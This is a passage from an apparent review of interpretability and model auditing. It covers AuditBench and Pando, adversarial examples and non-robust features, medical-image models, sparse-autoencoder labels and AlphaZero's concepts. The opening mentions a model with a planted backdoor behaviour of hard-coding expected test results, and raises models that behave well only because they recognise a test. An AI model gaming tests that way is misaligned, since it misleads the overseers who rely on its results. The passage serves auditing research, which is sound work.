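In AuditBench, the agent often neglected the tools it had. In two-thirds of the investigations where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did so. It also misread good evidence. One model had a planted behaviour of cheating on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, where a tool can surface relevant evidence and still not improve the investigation. They think a better agent might narrow the gap.

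The participants in the apartment study had a similar problem. The weights they saw were accurate but seem to have distracted them from the model's mistakes. A tool can also lead its user to rely less on better methods. When the AuditBench agent received summaries of an automated testing program's conversations with the model, it questioned the model directly only about a third as often. It then found one behaviour, a concern for animal welfare, in 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 without the summaries.

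In the Pando experiment, the fault lay more with the tools. Zhong and colleagues bypassed the predictor and checked directly whether each tool's scores distinguished the fields in the rule from the others. Gradient methods did this with an AUROC above 0.79, while sparse-autoencoder scores were at about 0.50, no better than guessing. The logit lens mostly reflected which field it was reading. That accounted for 47% of the variation in its scores, and whether the rule used the field accounted for only 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. No reviewer, however skilled, could have learned much about the rule from the logit lens's scores. (The sparse autoencoders came ready-made rather than from the retrained models, so they may have had no entry for the new rules.)

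This supports the distinction between information that a model contains and information that it uses. Gradients estimate how the output would change, while the tools that failed mostly describe what the activations contain. The three tools in the CHIVE experiment also only read activations, and AuditBench included no gradient attribution, so neither experiment tested the one kind of internal tool that helped in Pando. Internal access may still help reviewers despite those results, but Pando doesn't establish that gradients would work as well on a large model whose inputs don't come in ten labelled fields.

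After the four teams of 2025, nearly all the evidence comes from language models using the tools, so there is much less evidence about human reviewers. The models may be better than people at reading thousands of feature labels and worse at noticing which one is strange.

### What failed predictions say about hidden faults

The CHIVE predictors received a behaviour and a possible cause, and had to decide whether the cause was real. A reviewer looking for a hidden fault has neither, but an internal tool might still help by suggesting a subject to ask about. The CHIVE result isn't evidence against that use. The sparse autoencoder helped in this way with the models that were sceptical of AI laws, although testing those models with many varied prompts worked better.

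The result matters more for the next step, when the reviewer wants to confirm a suspicion. For most behaviour, the reviewer can edit the prompt and see what happens, and a full CHIVE investigation costs only one or two dollars. But some suspicions can't be tested this way, such as the suspicion that a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test, although it never wrote this down. No simple edit removes that recognition and leaves everything else the same, so the reviewer would have to rely on a tool's reading of the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their questions are only a stand-in for cases like this. Still, a reviewer has little reason to trust such tools to identify causes that nobody can check if three of them add nothing on questions with checkable answers.

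The experiment provides less evidence about tools that change a model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because using them comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Reviewers can use these tools. In the 2025 game, switching the features for reward-model errors on and off provided the evidence that they caused the chocolate in the omelette. A reviewer with full access to a model could ask for the same test of any feature that a developer names as a cause.

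## Patterns in data that models use and people cannot recognise

A reviewer can ask a developer to switch off a feature and show what changes, but only if someone has identified the feature. Image models also use patterns that people can't see even when looking straight at them, and a reviewer may have to judge a model that depends on these patterns.

### Adversarial examples

The first clear sign of such patterns came from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in whatever way most misleads a model. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported that several types of model give wrong answers to such inputs with high confidence. In the paper's best-known example, a network identified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change that people couldn't detect.

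Goodfellow and colleagues attributed models' sensitivity to small, deliberate changes in their inputs mainly to the way networks add up weighted inputs. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixel values, and a model computes a score by multiplying each value by 0.1 or −0.1 and adding the results. If an attacker moves every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by only about 0.1.

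This explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not why models give weight to details that people ignore. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of these details are real patterns that also help to classify new pictures, rather than random quirks of the training pictures, as many researchers had assumed. Training for accuracy alone doesn't favour ears or tails over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

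### Useful features and robust features

Their definitions apply to a choice between two classes, such as dogs (*y* = +1) and cats (*y* = −1). A feature *f* turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled so that its average over all pictures is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over all pictures. The product *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive when the feature points to the right class. Now suppose that an attacker can add a change δ to each picture, from a set of allowed changes that are usually too small to notice. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

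E[min over allowed δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ

A γ-robustly useful feature still points to the right class on average after the worst allowed change to every picture. A useful non-robust feature predicts the class in unaltered pictures but isn't γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more.

For example, suppose two measurements describe each picture. Ear shape is +1 for dog-like ears and −1 for cat-like ears, and it matches the label in 90% of pictures. A faint texture is +0.01 or −0.01, and its sign matches the label in 95%. Scaling multiplies the texture by 100 and leaves ear shape unchanged. The attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.02.

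| Feature | Average of *y* · *f*(*x*) | Largest shift in *f* | Average after the worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Faint texture | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 | 2 | −1.1 |

The texture is more useful than ear shape, but it is non-robust. A model that used only the texture would classify 95% of ordinary pictures correctly but none of the altered ones, because subtracting 0.02 from a dog's +0.01 gives −0.01, the usual value for a cat. A model that used only ear shape would classify 90% of both correctly.

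Developers can reduce a model's reliance on non-robust features through adversarial training, in which they search for the worst allowed change to each training picture and train the model to give the right answer anyway. In this example, a model that switched from the texture to ear shape would be five percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures.

### Training on labels that look wrong

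To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original pictures.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class and changed the picture imperceptibly until the classifier assigned it to that class.
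3. They relabelled the picture as the target class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new classifier on the relabelled pictures alone.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

In one version, the targets were random, so the visible features had almost no connection with the new labels. In the other, each class had a fixed target. If every dog is relabelled "cat", dog-like ears predict the label in training, but a classifier that relies on them will get ordinary pictures wrong.

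Two other teams have since run both versions: Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. These are the accuracies on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, where guessing would give 10%:

| Training set | Ilyas and colleagues | Springer and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
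|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 46.8% | 62.0% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 21.9% | 33.4% |

On larger photographs in nine classes, Ilyas and colleagues got 87.9% accuracy with random targets and 64.4% with fixed targets, compared with about 11% for guessing.

These results are surprising because a person who learned from the same pictures would do very badly on ordinary ones. Someone who had seen only dogs labelled "cat" would call the next dog a cat. In the example with two measurements, a classifier that learned from ear shape in the fixed-target set would classify only 10% of ordinary pictures correctly, while one that learned from texture would classify 95% correctly. The real classifiers must have learned a pattern that people can't see in the altered pictures and that also occurs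 in ordinary ones.

The altered pictures might contain faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of a cat's outline. Gabriel Goh examined the experiment and found that such traces could produce a small amount of accuracy with random targets. The traces poorly explain the results with fixed targets, because there the visible features of the original picture favour the wrong answer.

The experiment shows that non-robust features are enough for fair accuracy, and that a model can learn them even when visible features also predict the label. It doesn't measure how much an ordinary classifier relies on them. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to what the model computes. If a model uses both ear shape and the texture, an explanation that mentions only ears is easy to understand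 but leaves out part of the reason for the answer.

### Whether the patterns are real features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that predicting a label is too weak a test of whether a pattern is a real feature. If someone stamped the same meaningless mark on every training picture of a dog, the mark would also predict "dog". They propose that a real feature should also be useful to models that learn in other ways.

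They therefore built one set of pictures containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones, and used four methods to train models on each set. One method used labels, and the other three had models match altered copies of the same picture, fill in missing patches, or remove added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. The two kinds of feature had seemed about equally useful when Ilyas and colleagues trained models only with labels.

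This is good evidence that the usefulness of these patterns depends on the training method, but that doesn't mean a reviewer can dismiss them. A pattern might predict a diagnosis reliably even if a model trained to fill in missing patches never learns it. Some suspicion is still justified, because a pattern that models learn under only one training method may be a product of that method.

Springer and colleagues think many non-robust features are more familiar than they look. A feature might respond to a small piece of something people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which looks like noise on its own. Others might respond to coincidental patterns in the dataset unrelated to dogs.

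To tell these apart, they took classifiers trained on relabelled pictures and tested them on a set designed to contain only robust features. They made each test picture by adjusting a random picture until its final activations in an adversarially trained model resembled those of the picture they wanted to imitate. A classifier that had learned only accidental patterns in the dataset should have done no better than chance.

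With random targets, the classifiers scored 21 to 23% on most versions of the CIFAR-10 test, where chance was 10%. With fixed targets, which guard against visible traces, the scores fell to 11 to 14%. The evidence is stronger on the nine-class photographs, where the fixed-target classifiers scored 22 to 25% and chance was about 11%. Some non-robust features therefore seem to be fragments of recognisable ones, but these results don't show what share. A reviewer still can't assume that someone will eventually name every pattern a model uses.

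### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial examples still have no widely accepted explanation. They favour superposition, the overlap between the directions that a network uses for different features. Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps slightly with 200 others, so that raising any one of them by 0.05 raises "cat" by 0.0025. Raising all 200 by that amount raises "cat" by 0.5, although nothing in the picture looks like a cat.

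In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that increasing superposition generally made the networks easier to mislead, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, as Gorton and Lewis would expect if those networks had less superposition. They don't claim to have shown that superposition is the only reason networks can be misled.

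Crawford and colleagues argue that an adversarial example either alters a pattern that really predicts the class or exploits a blind spot in one network. To tell the two apart, they trained four more copies of a network, each starting from different random weights. If an altered picture also changes the copies' answers, it probably involves a pattern in the data, since all the copies learned from the same pictures. If it misleads only the original network, they call the example a bug.

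By the researchers' most generous threshold, 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary network were bugs when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, but only 0.2% were when the limit was 8/255. The researchers also produced bugs deliberately and applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to them. The network then classified 86% of these pictures correctly, compared with under 5% of ordinary adversarial examples. When the researchers repeated the relabelling experiment with bugs, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to about chance. Both sides of the original dispute therefore seem to have been right about some adversarial examples.

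Non-robust features can also mislead a model when nobody has altered the picture. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered photographs. The ordinary network was right and the other wrong on 10.0% of them, and the reverse was true on 4.3%. If non-robust features explain these differences, they helped the ordinary network on about 5,000 photographs and misled it on more than 2,000.

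To test that explanation, the team removed fine detail from the photographs that only the adversarially trained network had classified correctly. The ordinary network, which had got all of these photographs wrong, then got 31.8% of them right. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because the network's accuracy on them could not have fallen. But the same treatment lowered its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on photographs that both networks had classified correctly, which suggests that the fine detail in the first group was misleading.

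Zhang and colleagues also found that when they cropped 2% from the edges, about a third of the photographs in the misleading group left it, but others replaced them, so the group stayed about the same size. A reviewer therefore can't solve the problem by listing the misleading photographs and asking the developer to fix them. Test results are most reliable when the tests use exactly the same cropping and resizing as the deployed model.

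### Noise, artefacts and knowledge beyond human perception

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks what people should do with predictive patterns they can't recognise. Buckner thinks the usual division of patterns into signal and noise leaves out artefacts, which arise from how people record or process the data.

A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact that reveals where a light source is, although nothing in the scene looks like the flare. Another example, the Gibbs phenomenon, occurs when an engineer approximates a sudden jump in a signal by adding smooth waves together. The result overshoots by about 9% of the jump, however many waves the engineer adds. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is but gives the wrong height, so whether someone can rely on it depends on which they need. Buckner concludes that whether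 a pattern counts as an artefact can depend on what people want to use it for.

Other patterns may be real but outside human perception. Many birds can distinguish colours that look the same to most people, so plumage that seems dull to us may stand out to a mate. Buckner speculates that models that predict how proteins fold use real patterns that are spread over the whole molecule and too complex for anyone to grasp. If so, rejecting every pattern that people can't recognise would mean giving up useful knowledge.

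He proposes three ways to make progress. Researchers could study which choices in a network's design produce which patterns, as they did when they traced chequerboard marks in computer-generated images to one step of the process that makes them. They could also check whether very different methods find the same pattern, though this works only if they know which parts of the method to vary. Finally, they could intervene in the world. For example, if changing a predicted pattern in a protein changes how the protein folds, the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact.

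How a reviewer should respond depends on the kind of pattern. If it is noise, the model's accuracy will fall on new cases from the same source. An ordinary test on fresh data is therefore enough to expose it, and the reviewer doesn't need to know what the pattern was.

A model that relies on an artefact will still pass that test, because the new cases come from the same cameras and software. The X-ray classifiers that used hospital markings passed such tests. The reviewer needs cases from other equipment and sites, and should ask whether models trained by different methods do equally well. If accuracy holds only for one scanner and its software, the reviewer can still endorse a claim limited to that set-up, as long as the developer retests the model whenever the set-up changes. If the claim covers other hospitals, the developer has to remove the model's dependence on the artefact or withdraw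 the claim.

A reviewer has good reason to treat the pattern as knowledge if it keeps predicting correctly across equipment, sites and training methods, and if interventions have the expected effects. A claim about the model's error rate can then be supported without anyone naming the pattern, just as doctors could rely on aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. But a reviewer shouldn't endorse a claim that the model's reasons are lawful or fair, because nobody knows what those reasons are.

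Often the evidence won't show whether a pattern reflects real knowledge or is an artefact. Treating it as an artefact then seems safer, since this requires only some extra testing and a narrower claim. The reviewer should also ask whether anyone would gain from altering the inputs. There may be little risk of this with a hospital's own scans, but a claimant who sends photographs to an insurer has a motive to change them. Where someone has such a motive, even a pattern that reflects real knowledge is a weakness if an invisible change can reverse it.

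### Medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets on five collections of medical images. Classifiers trained this way reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% when detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%.

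The team also compared ordinary models with adversarially trained ones, first on normal test images and then on versions with added blur, noise, contrast changes and similar damage. The scores average the accuracy for each class:

| Images | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, normal | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, normal | 82.9% | 72.6% |
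| Retinal scans, degraded | 27.7% | 60.9% |

A reviewer who tested only on normal images would choose the ordinary model both times, which would be a bad mistake if the hospital's images were sometimes blurred. But the adversarially trained models also lost a lot of accuracy, so the reviewer might reasonably reject both. The pneumonia X-rays were an exception, because adversarial training didn't give the best results on the degraded versions. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and Mouton and colleagues didn't test images from other hospitals. Training on degraded images might also have narrowed the gap.

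Models can also find personal information in medical images that doctors can't. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina, and it distinguished men from women with an AUROC of 0.97. Eye specialists knew of no way to do this. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't do. The AUROCs were between 0.91 and 0.99, including on data from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images.

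Gichoya and colleagues tried to explain how the networks predicted race from X-rays, but didn't find an explanation. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases predicted it with 0.61. The networks still predicted race well from images filtered so heavily that people could no longer tell they were X-rays. This pattern therefore doesn't seem fragile in the way the faint texture was, although nobody can see it. A reviewer shouldn't assume that a feature is non-robust because people can't recognise it.

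To check that a model can predict a patient's recorded sex or race from an image, a reviewer can compare its predictions with hospital records at several sites. This validation is a good substitute for recognising the pattern the model uses, so it doesn't matter that no doctor could check a prediction by looking at the image.

A reviewer may have to judge whether a model that diagnoses disease uses race to do so. They can't easily test this by editing the input. In a loan application, a reviewer can change the postcode and run the model again, but nobody knows which pixels to change in an X-ray. Deleting race from the patient's file doesn't remove information about race from the image. A probe might show that the model's activations contain this information, but not that the diagnosis depends on it.

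Although nobody knows what the model detects in the images, the reviewer can still compare its error rates between groups. This comparison can reveal a problem that does not show up in the overall rate.

This works only if the recorded diagnoses are right. Suppose 100 patients in one group had a disease, but doctors missed it in 20 of them and recorded those 20 as healthy. A model that reproduced the records perfectly would miss the same 20 patients and appear to make no mistakes. As with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, more tests against the same records wouldn't reveal the errors. The reviewer would need a separate check on the diagnoses, such as a later biopsy, or evidence of how the model reached its answers.

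Doctors can't see a patient's race in an X-ray, so they may not suspect that a model uses it. A reviewer should therefore compare error rates for every group in the records that might matter, whether or not anyone believes that the images reveal it. Small groups limit what this comparison can establish. If the model makes no mistakes on 20 patients from one group, its error rate for that group could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. The reviewer can't calculate an error rate for a group that nobody recorded.

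## Internal concepts that match no human concept

If nobody can name the pattern that a model uses in an X-ray, a reviewer might hope to identify it by looking inside the model. But the units inside a model can be just as hard to name. (A unit here is a single neuron or a single entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.)

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts changes over time. Nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had hunting concepts that nobody understands today.

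On his account, part of a model represents a concept if the part is active when the input contains an instance of the concept, and if removing or changing the part changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can't solve ordinary addition problems without it. A unit that is active for every asthma patient but has no effect on the predicted risk meets only the first condition.

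### Four reasons a unit may resist understanding

A unit may seem to match no human concept for any of four reasons. Several concepts may share the unit because of superposition, so that it is active for both tigers and cars, for example. The unit's boundary may differ from that of the nearest human concept, so that it is active for tigers and some leopards. The tool may have left out whatever drives the behaviour, in which case the reviewer is looking at the wrong units. Finally, people may have no concept for what the unit represents.

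Not having thought of the right concept is a different problem from any of these. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who knows what surprise is but doesn't know that it predicts how many people click on a headline. Once a tool points this out, the researcher understands it immediately.

Each reason calls for a different test:

| Reason | Test | Result that points to it |
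|---|---|---|
| Several concepts share the unit | Sort the inputs that activate it into groups, and have people learn from some groups and predict its activity on others | Each group is easy to describe, but learning about one doesn't help with the next |
| Its boundary differs from the human one | Compare the unit with the nearest human concept on all available inputs | The two overlap a lot, but one extends well beyond the other |
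| The tool leaves it out | Replace the model's activations with the tool's reconstruction and let the model finish | The behaviour disappears |
| People have no such concept | Rule out the other reasons, then ask whether any description in existing words predicts the unit's activity | No description works, although the unit behaves consistently and affects the output |

To test the boundary, a reviewer needs two numbers. Precision is the share of the inputs activating the unit that belong to the concept. Recall is another name for sensitivity, the share of the concept's inputs that activate the unit. A common summary of the two is

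F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is 1 for a perfect match. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares units in this way with concepts that people marked in images. It adds a stricter test, which uses images that differ in exactly one concept and checks whether the matching unit responds in the right direction.

A shared unit is the hardest thing to tell apart from a concept that people lack. To someone without the concept of a predator, a unit that is active for sharks and eagles would look like a mixture of two unrelated things. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that whether a unit seems to mix concepts depends on the human vocabulary. This is why the test in the table has people learn when a unit is active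 and then predict its activity on new groups. People who had studied the predator unit's activity on sharks and eagles might correctly guess that it is active for wolves. If a unit combined tigers and cars by accident, studying its activity on them would not help people predict its activity on other groups.

### Units for first letters

Zhang and colleagues measured boundaries for an unambiguous concept, the first letter of a word. They took the 168,964 tokens in Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary that consist only of English letters and ran 36 sparse autoencoders of various kinds and sizes on the model's activations. For each of the 936 pairs of a letter and an autoencoder, they picked the most specific unit that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter.

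The researchers counted a unit as matching a letter if at least 70% of the tokens that activated the unit started with that letter. Only 5% of the pairs passed this generous test, and no unit matched its letter exactly. In 55% of the pairs, the unit was active on nearly all the tokens that start with the letter (median recall 0.97), but it was active on 2.7 times as many tokens as start with the letter. For example, the unit for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". When the researchers instead picked the unit with the best F1 for each letter, the share of matches was still 5%.

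Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place, so the units seem to stand for something like "this letter near the start", though that description is also inexact. Zhang and colleagues compared several descriptions with the units across the whole vocabulary, including "starts with the letter" and "is among the first two letters", and none had an F1 score above 0.65.

The model may still have the human concept. A linear probe on its activations identified the first letter with 95.8% accuracy, so the activations contained that information in a simple form. Much of the mismatch may come from how the autoencoders divided up the activations. A reviewer who finds no unit for a concept therefore shouldn't conclude that the model lacks it.

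A neat label would hide the other tokens that a unit responds to. Suppose a typical unit is active on 2,700 tokens, including 970 of the 1,000 that start with "b". A reviewer who tests the label "starts with b" on tokens that start with "b" will find that the unit is active on 97% of them. If they instead check the tokens that activate the unit, they will find that only 36% start with "b".

The way a reviewer samples test cases can hide the same problem. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a rule for the "b" unit, and the rule scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Suppose a rule correctly accepts 90% of the unit's 2,700 tokens and wrongly accepts 2% of the other 166,300. In a sample of 100 tokens from inside the unit and 100 from outside, it accepts 90 correctly and 2 wrongly, for an F1 of 0.94. On the whole vocabulary, it accepts 2,430 correctly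 and 3,326 wrongly, and its F1 falls to 0.57 because tokens outside the unit are far more common than in the balanced sample.

A misleading label could have serious consequences in a hospital. Suppose a developer switches off a unit labelled "pregnant" in a pneumonia network and the predicted risks change. The reviewer might conclude that the network uses pregnancy. But if the unit is also active for many patients who recently visited a hospital for other reasons, the network may be using those visits instead. The reviewer could check by switching the unit off separately for pregnant patients and for the others who activate it.

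### The coffee unit and the coffin

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested labels that a language model had written for units in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. A unit labeled "references to coffee" was active on the word "coffee" but also on "coffin", because the model splits both words into tokens that include "coff", and the unit responds to that token.

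When asked to continue a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something, the model normally used the word "coffin". With the unit suppressed, it used other words instead, such as "casket". Another unit, labelled as being about Morocco, was active on "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals".

Ronge and colleagues apply Freiesleben's two conditions, and the coffee unit fails them for the concept of coffee but appears to meet both for the letters "coff". People already understand this pattern, so a better label would solve the problem. But an intervention wouldn't necessarily reveal the wrong label. If a developer suppressed the unit only on prompts about coffee, the model might well use the word "coffee" less, which would seem to confirm the label. To find the error, someone had to try an input where the labels "coffee" and "coff" led to different predictions.

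Some labels in the same model worked well. A different coffee unit was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a cocktail.

Other labels did not distinguish between units. Three units in different layers had the identical label "references to coffee", yet they were active on different words and had different effects on the model's output. In one layer, five units had slightly different coffee labels. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label, but the intended unit was the most active of the five for only two of the sets. A unit labelled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

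Ronge and colleagues picked these cases to show what can go wrong, so the cases aren't evidence of how often labels fail. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use such units where safety is critical.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

A reviewer may also search through every unit without finding the relevant one, because a sparse autoencoder doesn't reproduce a model's activations perfectly. If *x* is the original activation and *x̂* the reconstruction, then

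*x* = *x̂* + *r*

where *r* is the leftover part, which has no units and no labels. Peng and colleagues think that losing this part helps to explain the results of a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which set 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's units did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly.

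Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap with photographs. A linear classifier trained on the original activations separated ten kinds of object with an F1 of about 0.998, while the best combinations of autoencoder units reached 0.897 for one type of autoencoder and 0.752 for another. The researchers warn that the comparison is uneven, because the linear classifier had more help from the labels and they scored it on its own training data. Some of the gap may therefore be due to the method rather than missing information.

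An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well on average and still miss something important. Suppose a planted fault affects one input in a million. If the autoencoder reconstructs nothing for that input, and the activation is of ordinary size, its average error rises by only about a millionth of the total variance. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the autoencoder to develop a unit for the fault.

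To test for this, a reviewer can replace *x* with *x̂* and check whether the model behaves the same way. Any error as large as *r* might disrupt the model, so the reviewer should compare the result with the effect of adding a random error of the same size. Training one probe on *x̂* and another on *r* gives more specific evidence. If only the probe on *r* can predict the behaviour, the units don't contain the information, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

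Unexplained activation may still be understandable. People might recognise the concept at once if a different autoencoder had a unit for it, or if someone trained a probe for it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best evidence on concepts that people lack comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of its concepts and teach them to four grandmasters.

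"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" searched AlphaZero's activations for directions associated with plans, meaning sequences of moves with a common purpose. A novelty filter kept only directions containing information from AlphaZero's own games that activations from human games lacked. A teachability filter then removed any that didn't help another AI agent that didn't already know the concept. The paper turned each remaining direction into a set of chess positions, with AlphaZero's move as the right answer.

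In the experiment, each grandmaster first tried to solve four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's calculations, but without a name or verbal explanation for any concept. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
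| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one position, AlphaZero first moved a bishop to a square where it provoked a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster had moved it directly. The advanced pawn left a weakness that mattered many moves later. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four plans for this concept before training and two of four afterwards.

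Teaching failed for another concept, which involved using extra space despite having less material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position before training but missed it in a new position afterwards. Schut and colleagues suspect that people rank such considerations differently from AlphaZero, for example by putting the king's safety first, and that this concept may take more examples to learn.

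The numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster got only one more position right. All four went through the same phases, so the study can't show how much they would have improved after seeing AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions. The new positions may also have been easier. The right answer was whatever AlphaZero played, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero rather than strength at chess. Still, all four improved, and they described some of the moves as new or unnatural, as one would expect if they had learned something unfamiliar.

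The concepts may not have been wholly new. Players already knew how to provoke a pawn move with a bishop, and the new part may be the long plan behind it. Schut and colleagues also found links between the extracted concepts and familiar ones such as controlling space. The grandmasters may therefore have learned new combinations of ideas they already had.

### New words for model concepts

The grandmasters learned these concepts without words, but a reviewer needs words to report them to other people. In *We Can't Understand AI using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for the concepts that models use, and teaching models new words for precise human concepts. They think a good new word should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information.

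They tested the proposal by teaching language models two new words. One let people control the length of a model's answers, and the other made its answers more varied. The results are encouraging for control, but they don't show that a new word can help anyone grasp a concept they lack, because people already understand length and variety.

A coined word could still be useful to reviewers if its definition includes example inputs, borderline cases, and measured effects. Without such a definition, the name "blick" gives a reviewer no more information about a unit than "unit 30028" does. By Freiesleben's standard, the concept would become a human one once somebody could use the word and communicate effectively with it.

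### The holist objection

Labelling units one at a time assumes that a single unit can have a meaning of its own. Holists about meaning think that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, explains why language models seem to fit this view. A model gives each word a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more, and words with similar meanings are close together. Two models can use completely different dimensions and still capture the same meanings if each word has the same neighbours in both, so a single dimension may have no meaning by itself.

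Sparse autoencoders seem to challenge holism about meaning. If they find separate features for "masculine", "royal" and "leader", perhaps the meaning of "king" is just a combination of these. Grindrod replies that holism still holds if the features are countable. He is interested in what language models suggest about meaning, and doesn't claim that they prove holism.

A practical version of the objection, which doesn't depend on any theory of meaning, is that a label for one unit may leave out what the unit does together with others. Zhang and colleagues found one unit for forms of the word "add" and another for verbs of sorting and arranging. The tokens that activated both were verbs for adding, inserting, removing and deleting, a clear category that a reader wouldn't infer from either unit's label. A short rule described the overlap well for 31% of 120 pairs of units that were often active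 together.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, offer a way to measure how much two units interact:

interaction = (overlap between their directions) × (average product of their activities)

Two units whose directions overlap heavily don't interact if they are never active on the same input. A reviewer can't tell from the directions alone whether two units are ever active together, and has to run the model on realistic data.

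Even the full set of active units may not track meaning as people see it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that similar texts tend to share active units, but that when experimenters changed a text's meaning in controlled ways, the changes in the set didn't match the changes in the human concepts. A reviewer therefore can't treat a list of active units as a list of the ideas in a text.

The holist objection that a unit may have no meaning in isolation is a good reason to distrust labels, but a reviewer can still measure a unit's effects by switching it off on a stated set of inputs and recording what happens. The result needs to include the conditions, because the same unit may have a different effect when other units are active. Freiesleben concludes that networks may well learn human concepts, but finds only weak evidence that they store these concepts in individual units.

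### How many of these concepts people could learn

Optimists can point out that models and people often arrive at the same concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's activations, even though the program had never seen a human game. The grandmasters then learned at least some of the concepts that had no human match. The journal version of that work, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), emphasised that the researchers had started without knowing what the new knowledge was or where to find it.

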